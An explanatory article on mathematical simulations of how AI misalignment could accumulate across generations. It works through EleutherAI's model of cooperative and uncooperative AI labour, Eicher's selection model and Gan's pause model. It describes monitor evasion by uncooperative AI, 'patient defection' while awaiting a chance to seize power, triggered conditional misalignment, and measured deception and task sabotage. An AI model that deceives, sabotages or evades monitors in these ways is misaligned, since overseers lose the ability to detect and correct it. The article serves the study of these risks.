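# Simulations of accumulating AI misalignment: predictive validity and sensitivity to assumptions

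## What these simulations are and what they claim

A simulation of accumulating AI misalignment is a mathematical model of how AI systems that act against their developers' intentions could become more common from one generation to the next. Modellers write equations for how such systems arise, how they shape their successors and how often developers catch and repair them. They then run the equations forward to see whether the misaligned fraction stays small or grows until people can no longer correct the systems. Several such models appeared in 2026, and some report the percentage of runs in which humans keep control as a probability.

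The case for building such models is that the relevant forces oppose each other. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, observes in presenting its model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour that more capable AI systems will be better both at evading monitors and at building them. It is hard to tell by verbal argument which effect is stronger, but a modeller who writes equations must at least put a number on each.

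In this literature, misalignment is a disposition to act against what the developers intended. CSIS, a Washington think tank, opens its primer *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* by cautioning that the word does not imply consciousness or malice, and that many of the best-known examples come from staged experiments. Misalignment is latent until someone detects it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on a set of recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when they told it they were bored on a road trip, but when they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. An auditor who asked only the standard questions would have passed this model. Further training on harmless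 conversation did not reliably fix the problem in other models, which had first been trained on insecure computer code. Even after up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, they could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code.

Latent misalignment does exist in the laboratory, although Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial. There is less evidence that it accumulates.

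### Why misalignment might accumulate

One reason is accidental leakage. Developers train AI systems partly by letting them attempt tasks in artificial environments that reward success, and an environment that mistakenly rewards cheating will teach cheating. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic found and fixed numerous faulty environments by screening them before training, but missed others, which the model trained on. Anthropic had not measured how effective the screening was, but nevertheless judged the overall risk from the model very low. Inspecting the later training data would not reveal some of the sources of misalignment that the report lists, such as behaviour that a model learns from the initial mass of text and that further training fails to suppress. EleutherAI also argues that when developers neglect the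 matter, cooperative systems tend to become uncooperative, while errors seldom cause the reverse.

A second reason is drift through repeated modification, since some AI agents revise their own behaviour from experience. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how rewarded departures from the rules accumulate in such an agent's memory until they outweigh its original training, and how other agents may then imitate it. Each step can look normal, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which cites a simulation where behaviour had diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions. That number is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because real deployments may vary much more or much less than the simulated one. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists "generational accumulation" among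 the effects that amplify threats to agents that modify themselves. As an invented example, a system that lost 1 percent of its remaining safety compliance in every generation would have lost about 40 percent after 50 generations (0.99 to the 50th power is roughly 0.6), assuming that every change is in the same direction and nobody repairs the damage.

Misalignment may also spread during deployment. A system that behaves well in every test before release can adopt a bad goal in some rare situation afterwards, and shared code, memory files or the open internet can then carry the goal to other copies. The system does not have to hide the goal from the earlier tests, because it did not yet have it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which during one episode often referred to itself as "MechaHitler"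 on X. The post describes this kind of spread as the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, but still quite unlikely with present systems, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning.

The last of the four is selection for systems that pass tests. Developers build on the models that score well, so a harmful trait that scores well gets passed on. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gave each model in a simulated population a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value, and let high scorers reproduce. When score and value were unrelated, 25% of beliefs could be expected to start out deceptive, meaning harmful but well scored. After selection, the deceptive share averaged 34.7% over 50 runs. When score and value agreed perfectly, it fell to zero. In this simulation, selection amplifies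 whatever error the tests contain. Selection does not always work against alignment. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment reduces an AI system's capacity to replicate, but it can still prevail if humans reward aligned systems enough, or restore them preferentially after a shock.

A race between developers is supposed to make all this worse by reducing checking and repair. Modellers call the strength of this effect race pressure, r, where r = 0 means no effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's classic argument that intense competition forces states or firms to give up safety standards for speed. The paper also has the result that if a catastrophe would hit every competitor alike, its size does not affect when each of them deploys. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the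 Bottom, Towards Alignment*, disputes the premise that competition undermines safety. In his view, the pressure to release new models has also given firms strong reasons to build better alignment tools. If Rinehart is right, r may be close to zero, so a modeller who gives it a large positive value is assuming that he is wrong.

### A small model

One equation is enough to put leakage, propagation and repair together. Let the misaligned share, u, be the fraction of AI systems (or of AI work) that is misaligned, whether or not anyone has noticed. Then, from one generation to the next,

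next u = k + (1 − d) g u.

The leakage k is the new misalignment that developers accidentally introduce in each generation. The self-propagation g is how much misalignment each unit of existing misalignment would cause in the next generation if nobody repaired anything. It includes the effects of imitation, spread in deployment and selection. The detection share d is the fraction of misalignment that developers catch and repair. Audits report an observed rate y, and the model assumes y = d u, meaning that auditors see exactly the misalignment that gets repaired.

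Take k = 0.02, g = 1.5 and d = 0.6. These values are for illustration only; nobody has measured them. Each unit of misalignment would cause 1.5 units in the next generation, repair removes 60 percent of that, and 0.6 units remain. Starting from a clean slate, u goes to 0.02, then to 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.032, then to 0.0392, in ever smaller steps. It settles where the next value equals the present one:

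u = k / (1 − (1 − d) g) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.05.

So in the long run 5 percent of systems are misaligned. Audits detect 3 percent (0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03), and the other 2 percentage points are latent misalignment.

Whether misalignment stays bounded depends on the product (1 − d) g, which works like the reproduction number in an epidemic. If the product is below 1, each unit of misalignment leaves less than one unit behind, and the total stays bounded. If it is exactly 1, the old misalignment passes on undiminished and every generation adds another 0.02, so the share keeps rising. If it is above 1, the share grows exponentially. With g = 1.5, the threshold is d = 1/3.

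Race pressure enters through d. If competition leads developers to check less and d drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the settled share rises from 0.05 to 0.08. At d = 0.4 the settled share is 0.20, four times the baseline, but the observed rate rises only from 0.03 to 0.08, because less checking lets misalignment grow and also hides part of that growth. The equation does not determine how far d falls for a given r, so the modeller has to decide.

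The model is linear, and u is a fraction. These two facts come into conflict once the share is large. With d back at 0.6 and g = 3, the product is 1.2 and the share passes 1 in the fourteenth generation, which would mean that more than all systems are misaligned. The trouble starts even below the threshold, since at a product of 0.98 the share "settles" at exactly 1. In reality growth must slow as misalignment runs out of aligned systems to convert, and people would presumably react to what they saw. The equation is a fair description of small shares and of whether they stay small. It has nothing useful to offer about a world in which most systems are misaligned. (EleutherAI places a similar limit on its own, much richer model.)

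### Reading a probability from many runs

The small model is deterministic, so the same parameter values always produce the same result. Modellers introduce probabilities when they don't know those values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter, and a computer draws random values from these distributions and solves the model thousands of times. The modeller also sets a threshold for failure. The "probability of catastrophe" is the fraction of draws in which the result crosses that threshold.

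This can be done by hand with the small model. Suppose k stays at 0.02 and d at 0.6, g is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3, and any long-run share above 0.10 counts as catastrophe. The long-run share exceeds 0.10 exactly when g is greater than 2 (from 2.5 upwards it does not settle). Half of the range lies above 2, so the model gives a 50 percent probability of catastrophe. If the modeller had stopped the range at 2.5, the probability would have been 33 percent. Both figures measure how much of the modeller's own uncertainty about g lies above 2, not how often anything happens in the world.

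EleutherAI's headline number is calculated the same way, with more parameters. In 35 percent of its sampled worlds, the uncooperative share of AI labour stays below 10 percent, a threshold the group calls somewhat arbitrary. The other 65 percent count as failures. Eicher's 50 runs per setting, by contrast, share the same parameters and differ only in the random events within the simulation. Their spread shows how much chance affects the results if the settings are right, but not whether the settings are right.

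### Forecasts, conditionals and explorations

The same simulation output can support three different claims. One is a forecast, a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. For example, EleutherAI expects that newer audits will eventually stop finding additional misbehaviour in older models, provided the testers use only tasks typical of those models' time.

A conditional statement gives the output that follows from a set of inputs. For example, if k = 0.02, g = 1.5 and d = 0.6, the share settles at 0.05, whether or not those inputs match the real world. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) provides a published example, a racing model that takes the probability of catastrophe at full speed as an input. When that probability is set to 75 percent, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than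 under a rule common to all developers. When it is set to 25 percent and the other parameters are refitted to match, the gap is 21 points. These results show how much the benefit of coordination depends on the danger, but they aren't evidence of how large the danger is, because the model takes it as given.

Some conditional results establish only that an outcome is possible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which catastrophe can occur despite a wide class of alignment tests, but acknowledges that this does not show how likely catastrophe is. Estimating that likelihood would require a prior distribution over the goals that training might produce. One natural candidate assigns higher probability to simpler goals, but the probability of any given goal can then be made as high or as low as one likes by changing the formal language used to measure simplicity.

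Exploring a model means looking for which inputs could matter, without claiming that any particular set of values is right. In the small model, doubling k only doubles the settled share, while raising g from 1.5 to 2.5 eliminates settling. That is a reason to measure g, even for someone who believes none of the baseline numbers.

Whether a model is good enough depends on which of these claims it is meant to support, and modellers distinguish three sorts of test. *Verification* asks whether the program correctly solves the modeller's equations. Eicher checked the simulated populations against an exact formula for the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection begins, though the formula does not cover the effects of selection. *Calibration* means choosing parameter values so that the model reproduces chosen data or a chosen target. EleutherAI, for example, set its leakage rate so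 that the model starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5 percent, assuming that monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour. A calibrated model matches its target by construction, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. Whether the data could have singled out those parameter values is a separate question, called identifiability. *Predictive validity* is how well a model's predictions about matters outside the fitted data agree with later observations.

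A conditional statement needs verification and a full list of its inputs. It needs calibration only when someone uses it to describe the actual world, because they then have to defend the "if". An exploration also needs verification, and its ranges must be wide enough to include the truth, though no range, however wide, will reveal a force that the equations leave out. Only a forecast needs verification, calibration and predictive validity. Predictive validity matters most, because a model can be free of programming errors, fit today's audits perfectly and still be wrong about next year's. EleutherAI's 35 percent is therefore a forecast only for someone who accepts the model's equations and sampled ranges as a description of the world. The group itself warns against using the model to identify one likely trajectory, and presents it as a proof of concept for one component of an early warning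 system.

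## A worked case: the EleutherAI model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

David Johnston built the EleutherAI model in 2026 to study whether the AI systems that produce the next generation of AI will stay mostly cooperative with human oversight. The model covers only the work of building AI, because faults in one generation can carry over to the next through that work. It does not address whether AI turns out well in other respects.

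### Two pools of labour

Johnston divides this AI work into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently mature audit, run later on the same frozen system in the same setting, would flag it as misbehaviour, and if it tends to pass the same dispositions on to successor systems. He counts by task, so a system that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks puts 5 percent of its work in the uncooperative pool. The uncooperative share of AI work is a version of the misaligned share in the small model, so u can stand for both.

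Human developers also help build AI, but their labour stays constant while AI labour grows, so h, the ratio of human to AI labour, keeps shrinking. The ratio starts at 5 because Johnston estimates that AI assistance currently speeds up human developers by about 20 percent. Once AI labour has grown fivefold, h is 1, which he calls parity. One unit of time in the model is the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72, so the equations don't depend on how many months that growth takes.

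New uncooperative work comes from two sources. Cooperative AI and humans produce some by accident, at the leakage rate k, and existing uncooperative work reproduces itself at the rate g. (Johnston gives humans and AI separate leakage rates but sets them equal in his central case, so one k is enough here.) In the small model, g was a multiplication factor per generation. Here it compares the two pools, and g = 1 means that uncooperative work reproduces itself exactly as well as cooperative work does. Before any repair, the new uncooperative work is

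G = k (1 − u + h) + g u.

Developers intercept a fraction f of this, called the fixed fraction, and the rest gets through:

U = (1 − f) G.

The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new production:

change in u = γ (U/T − u).

T is all new work, and γ (gamma) is the speed at which new systems replace old ones. If 10 percent of new work is uncooperative and u is 5 percent, u rises. A larger γ makes u rise faster but does not change its final value.

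Total production needs a small correction, because some repairs waste work. A filter that blocks a bad output throws the whole output away, whereas retraining the system ideally leaves an equally capable system that behaves better. Johnston writes δ (delta) for the fraction of intercepted work that is lost, which gives

T = (1 − u) + h + g u − δ f G.

The remaining intercepted work joins the cooperative pool.

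### Monitoring, evasion and repair

In the small model, a single detection share d stood for both noticing misbehaviour and repairing it. Johnston separates the two, since a developer can know about a fault for months before fixing it. He tracks three stocks, each measured per unit of AI labour: b is the coverage of faults that developers have documented but not yet fixed, s is the coverage of faults they have fixed, and e is the failure surface that monitoring does not reach. From these he calculates

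observed fraction o = (b + s) / (b + s + e),

fixed fraction f = s / (b + s + e).

Audits report o times u. Only f holds the uncooperative pool back.

The stocks change as follows:

change in b = M/T − ρ b − b,

change in s = ρ b − s,

change in e = E/T − e.

M is new monitoring coverage, which humans and cooperative AI produce. The fix rate ρ (rho) is the speed at which documented faults get fixed. The last term in each line is dilution. When AI labour doubles and nobody adds to a stock, the stock per unit of labour halves. Monitoring therefore has to grow as fast as AI labour to keep coverage per unit of labour constant.

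E, the new failure surface, has a passive and an active part. Larger and more autonomous systems are harder to check even if they aren't trying to hide anything, so every unit of automation adds some failure surface. Uncooperative labour adds more by developing ways to evade monitors. The evasion advantage, a, is the amount of evasion a unit of uncooperative labour produces divided by the amount of monitoring a unit of cooperative labour produces. It reflects how much effort each side makes as well as any natural advantage. If neither side has a natural advantage but uncooperative systems use half their capacity for evasion and cooperative ones use a tenth of theirs for monitoring, a is 5.

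These equations contain a feedback loop that the small model lacks. A larger uncooperative pool produces more evasion and leaves less labour for monitoring, so the observed fraction falls. The fixed fraction falls with it, and more uncooperative work gets through.

### Where the numbers come from

The table sorts the central values by the kind of support they have.

| Measured | Inferred from a proxy | Set by symmetry or convenience | Solved for so that the model matches today |
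|---|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour: 2.5% | Observed fraction today, o: 50% | Self-propagation, g: 1 | Leakage, k: 0.062 |
| | Fix rate, ρ: 1.27 | Evasion advantage, a: 2 | Uncooperative share today, u: 5% |
| | Doubling time of AI labour: 5 months | AI leakage equal to human leakage | Monitoring output per unit of labour: about 1 |
| | Human labour relative to AI labour, h: 5 | AI and humans equally good at monitoring | Passive failure surface per unit of automation: about 1 |
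| | Turnover, γ: 1.75 | Long-run observed fraction while u is small: 50% | |
| | | Lost fraction of intercepted work, δ: 0.7 | |

The only entry in the first column is a compromise between two different measurements. One comes from OpenAI, which monitors its models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) in real use. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from a Washington think tank, describes OpenAI as the first frontier developer to disclose such monitoring. The measured deception rates ranged from about 4.8 percent for the model o3 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The other measurement comes from Google DeepMind's Gram audits, in which Gemini models sabotaged about 2 to 3 percent of simulated coding and research tasks. That rate fell to fractions of a percent when the auditors made the scenarios more natural.

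Neither measurement shows whether the misbehaviour propagates itself, which is half of Johnston's definition. Some of what developers count as deception seems unlikely to do so. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists the deceptive behaviours tested, including asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citations. Johnston accepts that today's misbehaviour is mostly poor at propagating itself, but he treats all of it as self-propagating because he expects it to become so. He calls this a crude way of modelling that expectation. The choice greatly affects the result. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends near 1.5 percent.

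The evidence for the observed fraction is even more indirect. In experiments where AI agents hide a side task, monitors catch about 30 to 90 percent of these tasks, depending on what the monitor can see. In cybersecurity, organisations have detected about 43 percent of intrusions themselves for a decade. Johnston bases his estimate of 50 percent on these figures. For the fix rate, he used alignment scores from five of Anthropic's model cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In those scores, known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. Dividing the five-month doubling time by that half-life gives a fix rate of roughly 1.27. The five-month figure is a compromise between the roughly seven months suggested by AI companies' revenue growth and the three to three and a half months suggested by growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

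Johnston supports some values in the third column with arguments, not measurements. He sets g to 1 partly because cooperative systems could copy any good strategy that uncooperative systems find for spreading themselves. He sets a to 2 because uncooperative systems should try harder, since one failed evasion may end an uncooperative system, while one missed detection does little harm to a cooperative system. He has no strong reason to prefer 2 to 10.

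The leakage rate, k, follows from the other numbers if we assume that today's uncooperative share, u, is in equilibrium. Dividing the observed 2.5 percent by the observed fraction of 50 percent gives u = 0.05. When the flow of documented faults is steady, ρ/(1 + ρ), or 56 percent, of them have been fixed, so f = 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28. With h = 5, total production is about 6 units, ignoring the small correction for lost work. For u to stay at 0.05, 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 units of new uncooperative work must get through. Since f = 0.28, 72 percent of it gets through, so G must be 0.30/0.72 = 0.417. Self-propagation supplies 0.05 of that. The remaining 0.367 must leak from 5.95 units of human and cooperative AI labour, so k = 0.367/5.95 = 0.062.

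The leakage rate k of 6.2 percent is inferred from the observed fraction, the fix rate, self-propagation and the assumption of equilibrium. Nobody has observed it, and an error in any of those inputs carries over into k.

### From 5 percent to 25 percent

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises from 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent. Johnston calls a path high-risk if the share exceeds 10 percent. The parameters stay constant throughout. The increase comes from the decline of human labour and the feedback through monitoring, and the equations give a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

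At the start, nearly nine tenths of new uncooperative work is leakage (0.367 of 0.417 units). Uncooperative AI work also reproduces itself, but it contributes little because humans still do most of the building. As AI labour grows, h goes to zero and AI work has to reproduce the whole pool. If the fixed fraction stayed at 28 percent, this change alone would take the share to about 16 percent.

The rest comes from evasion. At u = 0.25, the stock equations give an observed fraction of about 34 percent and a fixed fraction of about 19 percent. G is then 0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.297, and total production is 0.96 after the correction for lost work. The uncooperative share of new production is 0.81 × 0.297/0.96 = 0.25, equal to u, so the published equations settle at the value Johnston reports. Self-propagation then accounts for 84 percent of new uncooperative work, almost the reverse of the starting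 split. Audits would find misbehaviour in about 8 percent of tasks (0.34 × 0.25), up from 2.5 percent today.

AI labour reaches parity with human labour after about a year. If it keeps doubling every five months, it reaches ten times human labour roughly 1.4 years later, and the share crosses 10 percent. The share passes 20 percent only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour. Johnston concludes that there may be no single moment at which people hand over control to AI. Developers would have to maintain cooperation throughout, not just in one critical generation.

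The value at which the uncooperative share settles, 25 percent, is also in the range where Johnston trusts the model least. Above 10 percent, uncooperative systems might openly attack cooperative ones, cooperative systems might run out of capacity to suppress them, or alarmed developers might move resources from growth to safety, and the equations include none of these possibilities. A reader who accepts the calibration therefore has more reason to believe that the share crosses 10 percent than that it stops at 25.

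### The sampled worlds

Johnston draws seven parameters at random for the Monte Carlo simulation. Below, "log-uniform" means that ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4.

| Parameter | Sampled range | Distribution | Central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.006 to 0.22 in 82% of draws, 0.22 to 0.95 in 18% | log-uniform in each part | 0.062 |
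| Leakage from humans | 0.045 to 0.085 | log-uniform | 0.062 |
| Evasion advantage | 0.73 to 5.48 | log-uniform | 2 |
| Self-propagation | 0.85 to 1.35 | uniform | 1 |
| Observed fraction today | 30% to 90% | uniform | 50% |
| Long-run observed fraction | 5% to 95% | uniform in log-odds | 50% |
| AI compared with humans at monitoring | 1/3 to 3 | log-uniform | 1 |

Because the draws are independent, they can produce odd combinations, such as monitoring that covers 90 percent of misbehaviour today but is heading for 5 percent in the long run. Johnston therefore rejects any draw in which the observed fraction is currently changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. Raising that limit to 20 points has little effect on the results.

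Of the worlds that remain, 35 percent end below the 10 percent line. He used 900 draws for statistics of this kind, so sampling error would move the figure by only about 3 points either way. The ranges he drew from matter more, because 70 percent of the self-propagation range lies above 1, where uncooperative work reproduces itself better than cooperative work. The leakage draws lean slightly the other way, with a median of about 0.054. Neither choice is unreasonable, but the 35 percent depends on both.

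The sampling also loosens the link to the one measured number, because every world starts with an uncooperative share of 5 percent while the observed fraction varies from 30 to 90 percent. The observed rate at the start therefore varies from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, which is within the 1 to 5 percent that Johnston thinks the data allow. But if monitors see only 30 percent of misbehaviour and report a rate of 2.5 percent, the true share is above 8 percent, and no sampled world starts that high.

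The figure also has no time limit. Johnston runs each world for 220 units of the clock, during which AI labour grows by a factor of about 10 to the power of 95. He runs them this long to find where the share settles, not because he expects such growth. A world that crosses 20 percent only after an implausible amount of growth still counts as a failure. But among worlds that end above 20 percent, half have crossed it by the time AI labour is about ten times human labour, and the fastest tenth cross it when the two are about equal.

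### What Johnston claims for the model

Johnston presents the model as only a proof of concept and cautions that its results assume that policy and the share of effort going to safety stay as they are. In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, he calls the predictions "not at all robust" and puts little weight on them. His main worry is that the outcome is very sensitive to leakage and self-propagation, which are both poorly known. A rise of only 3 or 4 percent in self-propagation is enough to turn the central case into full takeover.

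EleutherAI's popular version, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, gives the 25 percent figure prominence and, as it acknowledges, leaves most of the caveats to the full post. The full post draws two policy conclusions if one takes the results at face value. The first is that investment in safety should roughly triple, which depends directly on the calibration. The second is that industry and governments should become able to change course quickly when warning signs appear. Johnston considers the second more robust because observed misbehaviour rises along with actual misbehaviour in most of his simulations, though some dangerous paths look almost the same as safe ones.

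Johnston is more hopeful about using the model in a control system with three zones, which the companion post sketches. In the green zone, the risk of takeover is low and measurements are reliable. The orange zone is a buffer in which developers still have time to correct the drift. In the red zone, measurements are failing or the risk is already too high, and Johnston does not promise that the system would detect this once it had happened. The model would be used to estimate how fast conditions can drift, so that a warning in the orange zone comes early enough. This is a smaller task than forecasting the outcome of AI development, and it uses the equations where they are most plausible. But it assumes that development starts in the green zone, and Johnston says that people would need other evidence for that.

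The hardest case for such a system is what Johnston calls patient defection, in which AI systems behave well almost all the time while waiting for a rare chance to gain power unseen. He argues that if these systems are few, they can do little to stop the research that would expose them. A group that can sabotage one research project in fifty will struggle to prevent a discovery that many projects could make. If they spread deliberately, the much larger cooperative side would probably find their method first by testing for it. If they become more common because of how AI develops, auditors should keep finding new misbehaviour in old systems for longer than before. Johnston presents these as plausible answers rather than proofs. All three depend on cooperative systems being a large majority, and the last also depends on auditors eventually learning to recognise the behaviour.

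EleutherAI similarly argues that, in general, deceptive systems can distort the observed record far more easily than they can change the underlying rates of leakage and propagation, so the model's mechanics should still hold even when the measurements are less accurate. This is a fair point about k and g, which the equations hold constant. It does not apply to the fixed fraction, because evasion reduces how much developers can find and repair, so the uncooperative pool grows faster.

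The model has drawn few published responses, although Johnston asked AI safety experts for criticism. One commenter on the companion post objects that cooperation is not always good, since AI systems may collude, and that it may be beneficial if misaligned systems fail to cooperate with each other. Johnston's definition answers part of this objection, because by "cooperative" he means cooperative with human oversight, not with other AI systems.

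The same reader's other objection is harder to answer. Johnston hopes to learn the true rate of misbehaviour by applying ever better audits to old systems until they stop finding more. The reader notes that a rising count is evidence of more real misbehaviour only if the rate of false alarms stays the same or is at least tracked. Suppose a system misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 tasks. An audit that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 950 will report about 73 cases, giving an estimated rate of over 7 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. Johnston lists a similar gap among the limitations of his model, which assumes that cooperative work is never repaired by mistake. Since he solves for leakage from the estimated rate of misbehaviour, false alarms in the audits would also raise k.

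## Does the output only restate the assumptions?

Only one of the numbers behind EleutherAI's 25 percent is a measurement. It is tempting to conclude that such a simulation returns its author's opinions with decimal places added. (In the 1970s, critics brought the same charge against *The Limits to Growth*, a computer model of the world economy.) Written out as an argument, the charge is:

1. A simulation's output follows from its inputs.
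2. The inputs that decide the output are judgements, not measurements.
3. So the output carries no evidence beyond those judgements.

Premise 1 is true if "inputs" includes the equations as well as the numbers. The small model's baseline values give a settled share of 5 percent only because of the equation that connects them. Random draws don't change this, because the average over enough runs approaches a value that the equations and the sampled ranges determine.

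Premise 2 is a factual claim that may be true of only some models. To check it for a given model, a reader has to find out where each input comes from and whether changing it would change the result.

The step to the conclusion is less secure. If "evidence" means new observations of AI systems, the conclusion holds for every simulation. But people don't see all the consequences of their beliefs, so they can still learn from a run. An output can also be more credible than the particular numbers that produced it. Nobody knows whether g is 1.5, but with d = 0.6 the misaligned share settles for every g below 2.5. A reader who accepts the equation and is sure only that g is below 2.5 should doubt the 5 percent figure but still believe that the share settles.

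### Eicher's selection model

The charge of restating the assumptions fits part of Eicher's simulation very well. In the simulation, models with high-scoring beliefs reproduce most. Eicher draws each belief's test score and true value from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, with a correlation ρ (rho) between them. Each test question activates a small random subset of beliefs, and a model's fitness is the average score of the beliefs its test activates. A second parameter, β (beta), controls how strongly fitness affects reproduction. In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies of their parents, so no new beliefs enter the population.

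Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs, which have a positive score and a negative value, is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π),

where arcsin is the inverse sine, in radians. This falls from 25 percent at ρ = 0 to about 17 percent at ρ = 0.5, 10 percent at ρ = 0.8 and zero at ρ = 1. After selection, the average ratio that Eicher reports falls steadily from 0.347 to zero over the same range.

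A reader can work out most of these results without running the simulation. At ρ = 1, there are no deceptive beliefs at the start, and exact copying cannot create any. At ρ = 0, half of all beliefs are harmful whatever their score. If selection removed every belief with a negative score, half of the remaining beliefs would be deceptive, and if it removed none, a quarter would be. The average deceptive share must therefore lie between 0.25 and 0.50. The reported 0.347 means that about 69 percent of the surviving beliefs had positive scores, and only that figure required a run. Eicher calls it a "relatively trivial conclusion" that better tests let fewer deceptive models through.

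The final true value is just as predictable. For beliefs drawn in this way, the expected true value is ρ times the score. The average score ended near 0.4 at every setting, so the average true value should rise from 0 to about 0.4 as ρ goes from 0 to 1. The simulated average rose from −0.028 to 0.398.

In the next version, Eicher draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have an average true value of 0.7 and deceptive ones −0.7, but both average 0.7 on the test. Neutral beliefs score only 0.2. Selection on the test can therefore drive out neutral beliefs but cannot separate benign from deceptive ones. Which of those two prevails depends on how common each was at the start and on luck. When the three clusters are about equally common, the average true value ends near zero because 0.7 and −0.7 cancel.

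Eicher finds it troubling that the final deceptive ratio is 0.318 when only 10 percent of beliefs come from the deceptive cluster. But the 10 percent covers only beliefs from that cluster, while the 0.318 includes every belief with a positive score and a negative value, many of them from the other clusters. If, for illustration, scores and values varied independently within each cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and the other two clusters were equally common, 26 percent of beliefs would count as deceptive before selection began. Most of the apparent rise would then come from the difference in definitions.

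The later versions give less predictable results. Eicher first adds mutation, which occasionally swaps one of a model's beliefs for a random new one. Under strong selection, this raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.96, which Eicher expected because mutation keeps supplying new beliefs to select from. But with mutation, selecting harder on the test makes the models slightly worse even as their scores rise sharply: their average true value falls from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection. Questions that activate groups of similar beliefs have almost no effect alone, but with mutation they raise the score further, to 0.99. Eicher's explanation is that low-scoring beliefs can spread along with similar ones that score well, as neighbouring genes do.

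Finally, Eicher lets the tests and the evaluators change during the run. By itself, replacing redundant questions with ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs unexpectedly lowered the models' average true value by 0.060 compared with an unchanging test. Eicher suggests that the change may disrupt the population before it adapts. Improving the evaluators reduced the deceptive ratio by 0.044 but also lowered test scores. The drop in the deceptive ratio mostly restates an assumption, because Eicher represents a better evaluator by a higher ρ.

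When Eicher combined changing tests, improving evaluators and mutation, the deceptive ratio fell by 0.087 and the average true value rose by 0.122. The separate effects of changing tests and improving evaluators add up to a slight fall in true value. Eicher concludes that the measures reinforce each other and that the combination improved all three outcomes, including the test score. The results do not support the claim about the test score, which changed by only −0.006, well within chance.

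### Gan's agreement clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long two rival countries would both keep to a pause in frontier AI development. In the model's central results, cooperation is possible until month 18.9 of the pause, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never possible.

The underlying model of AI progress contains a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's blog post on regulation, *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). To illustrate how a monthly cap on risk might work, the group imagined independent assessors and invented estimates for them. In this example, going from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. Regulation based on risk assessments lowers the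 chance to around 40 percent. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment.

Gan uses the 75 percent and 40 percent probabilities of catastrophe as calibration targets. A probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard H through P = 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent requires a hazard of 1.39, and Gan scales the hazard equation to produce it. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause lowers the total hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, which corresponds to 40 percent. This means that a year of safety research must multiply all later hazard by about 0.36. As Gan acknowledges, the AI Futures Project attached the 40 percent to a system of risk assessment, not to a pause, so applying it to a pause is a further assumption.

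| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Catastrophe probability after the 12-month pause | 40% | AI Futures Project's example, for a different policy |
| Follower's lag; time to catch a halted leader | 6 months; 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimates (a lead of 4 to 8 months; about a year) |
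| Doubling time of computing power | 6 months | Assumed |
| National payoffs; cost of monitoring | see below | Chosen for illustration |
| Follower's catch-up time after two years of pause | 5.7 months | Derived |
| Shortest warning time that allows cooperation | 6.9 months | Derived |
| Last month of possible cooperation | 18.9; 31.8; never | Derived |

During the pause, both countries stop advancing their AI but keep installing computing power, so a country that starts cheating later closes the same gap faster. In Gan's equations, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started cheating immediately, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader has only that long to notice and respond.

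Next come the payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. Inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so a cheat stays undetected for w months with probability e^(−mw). Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

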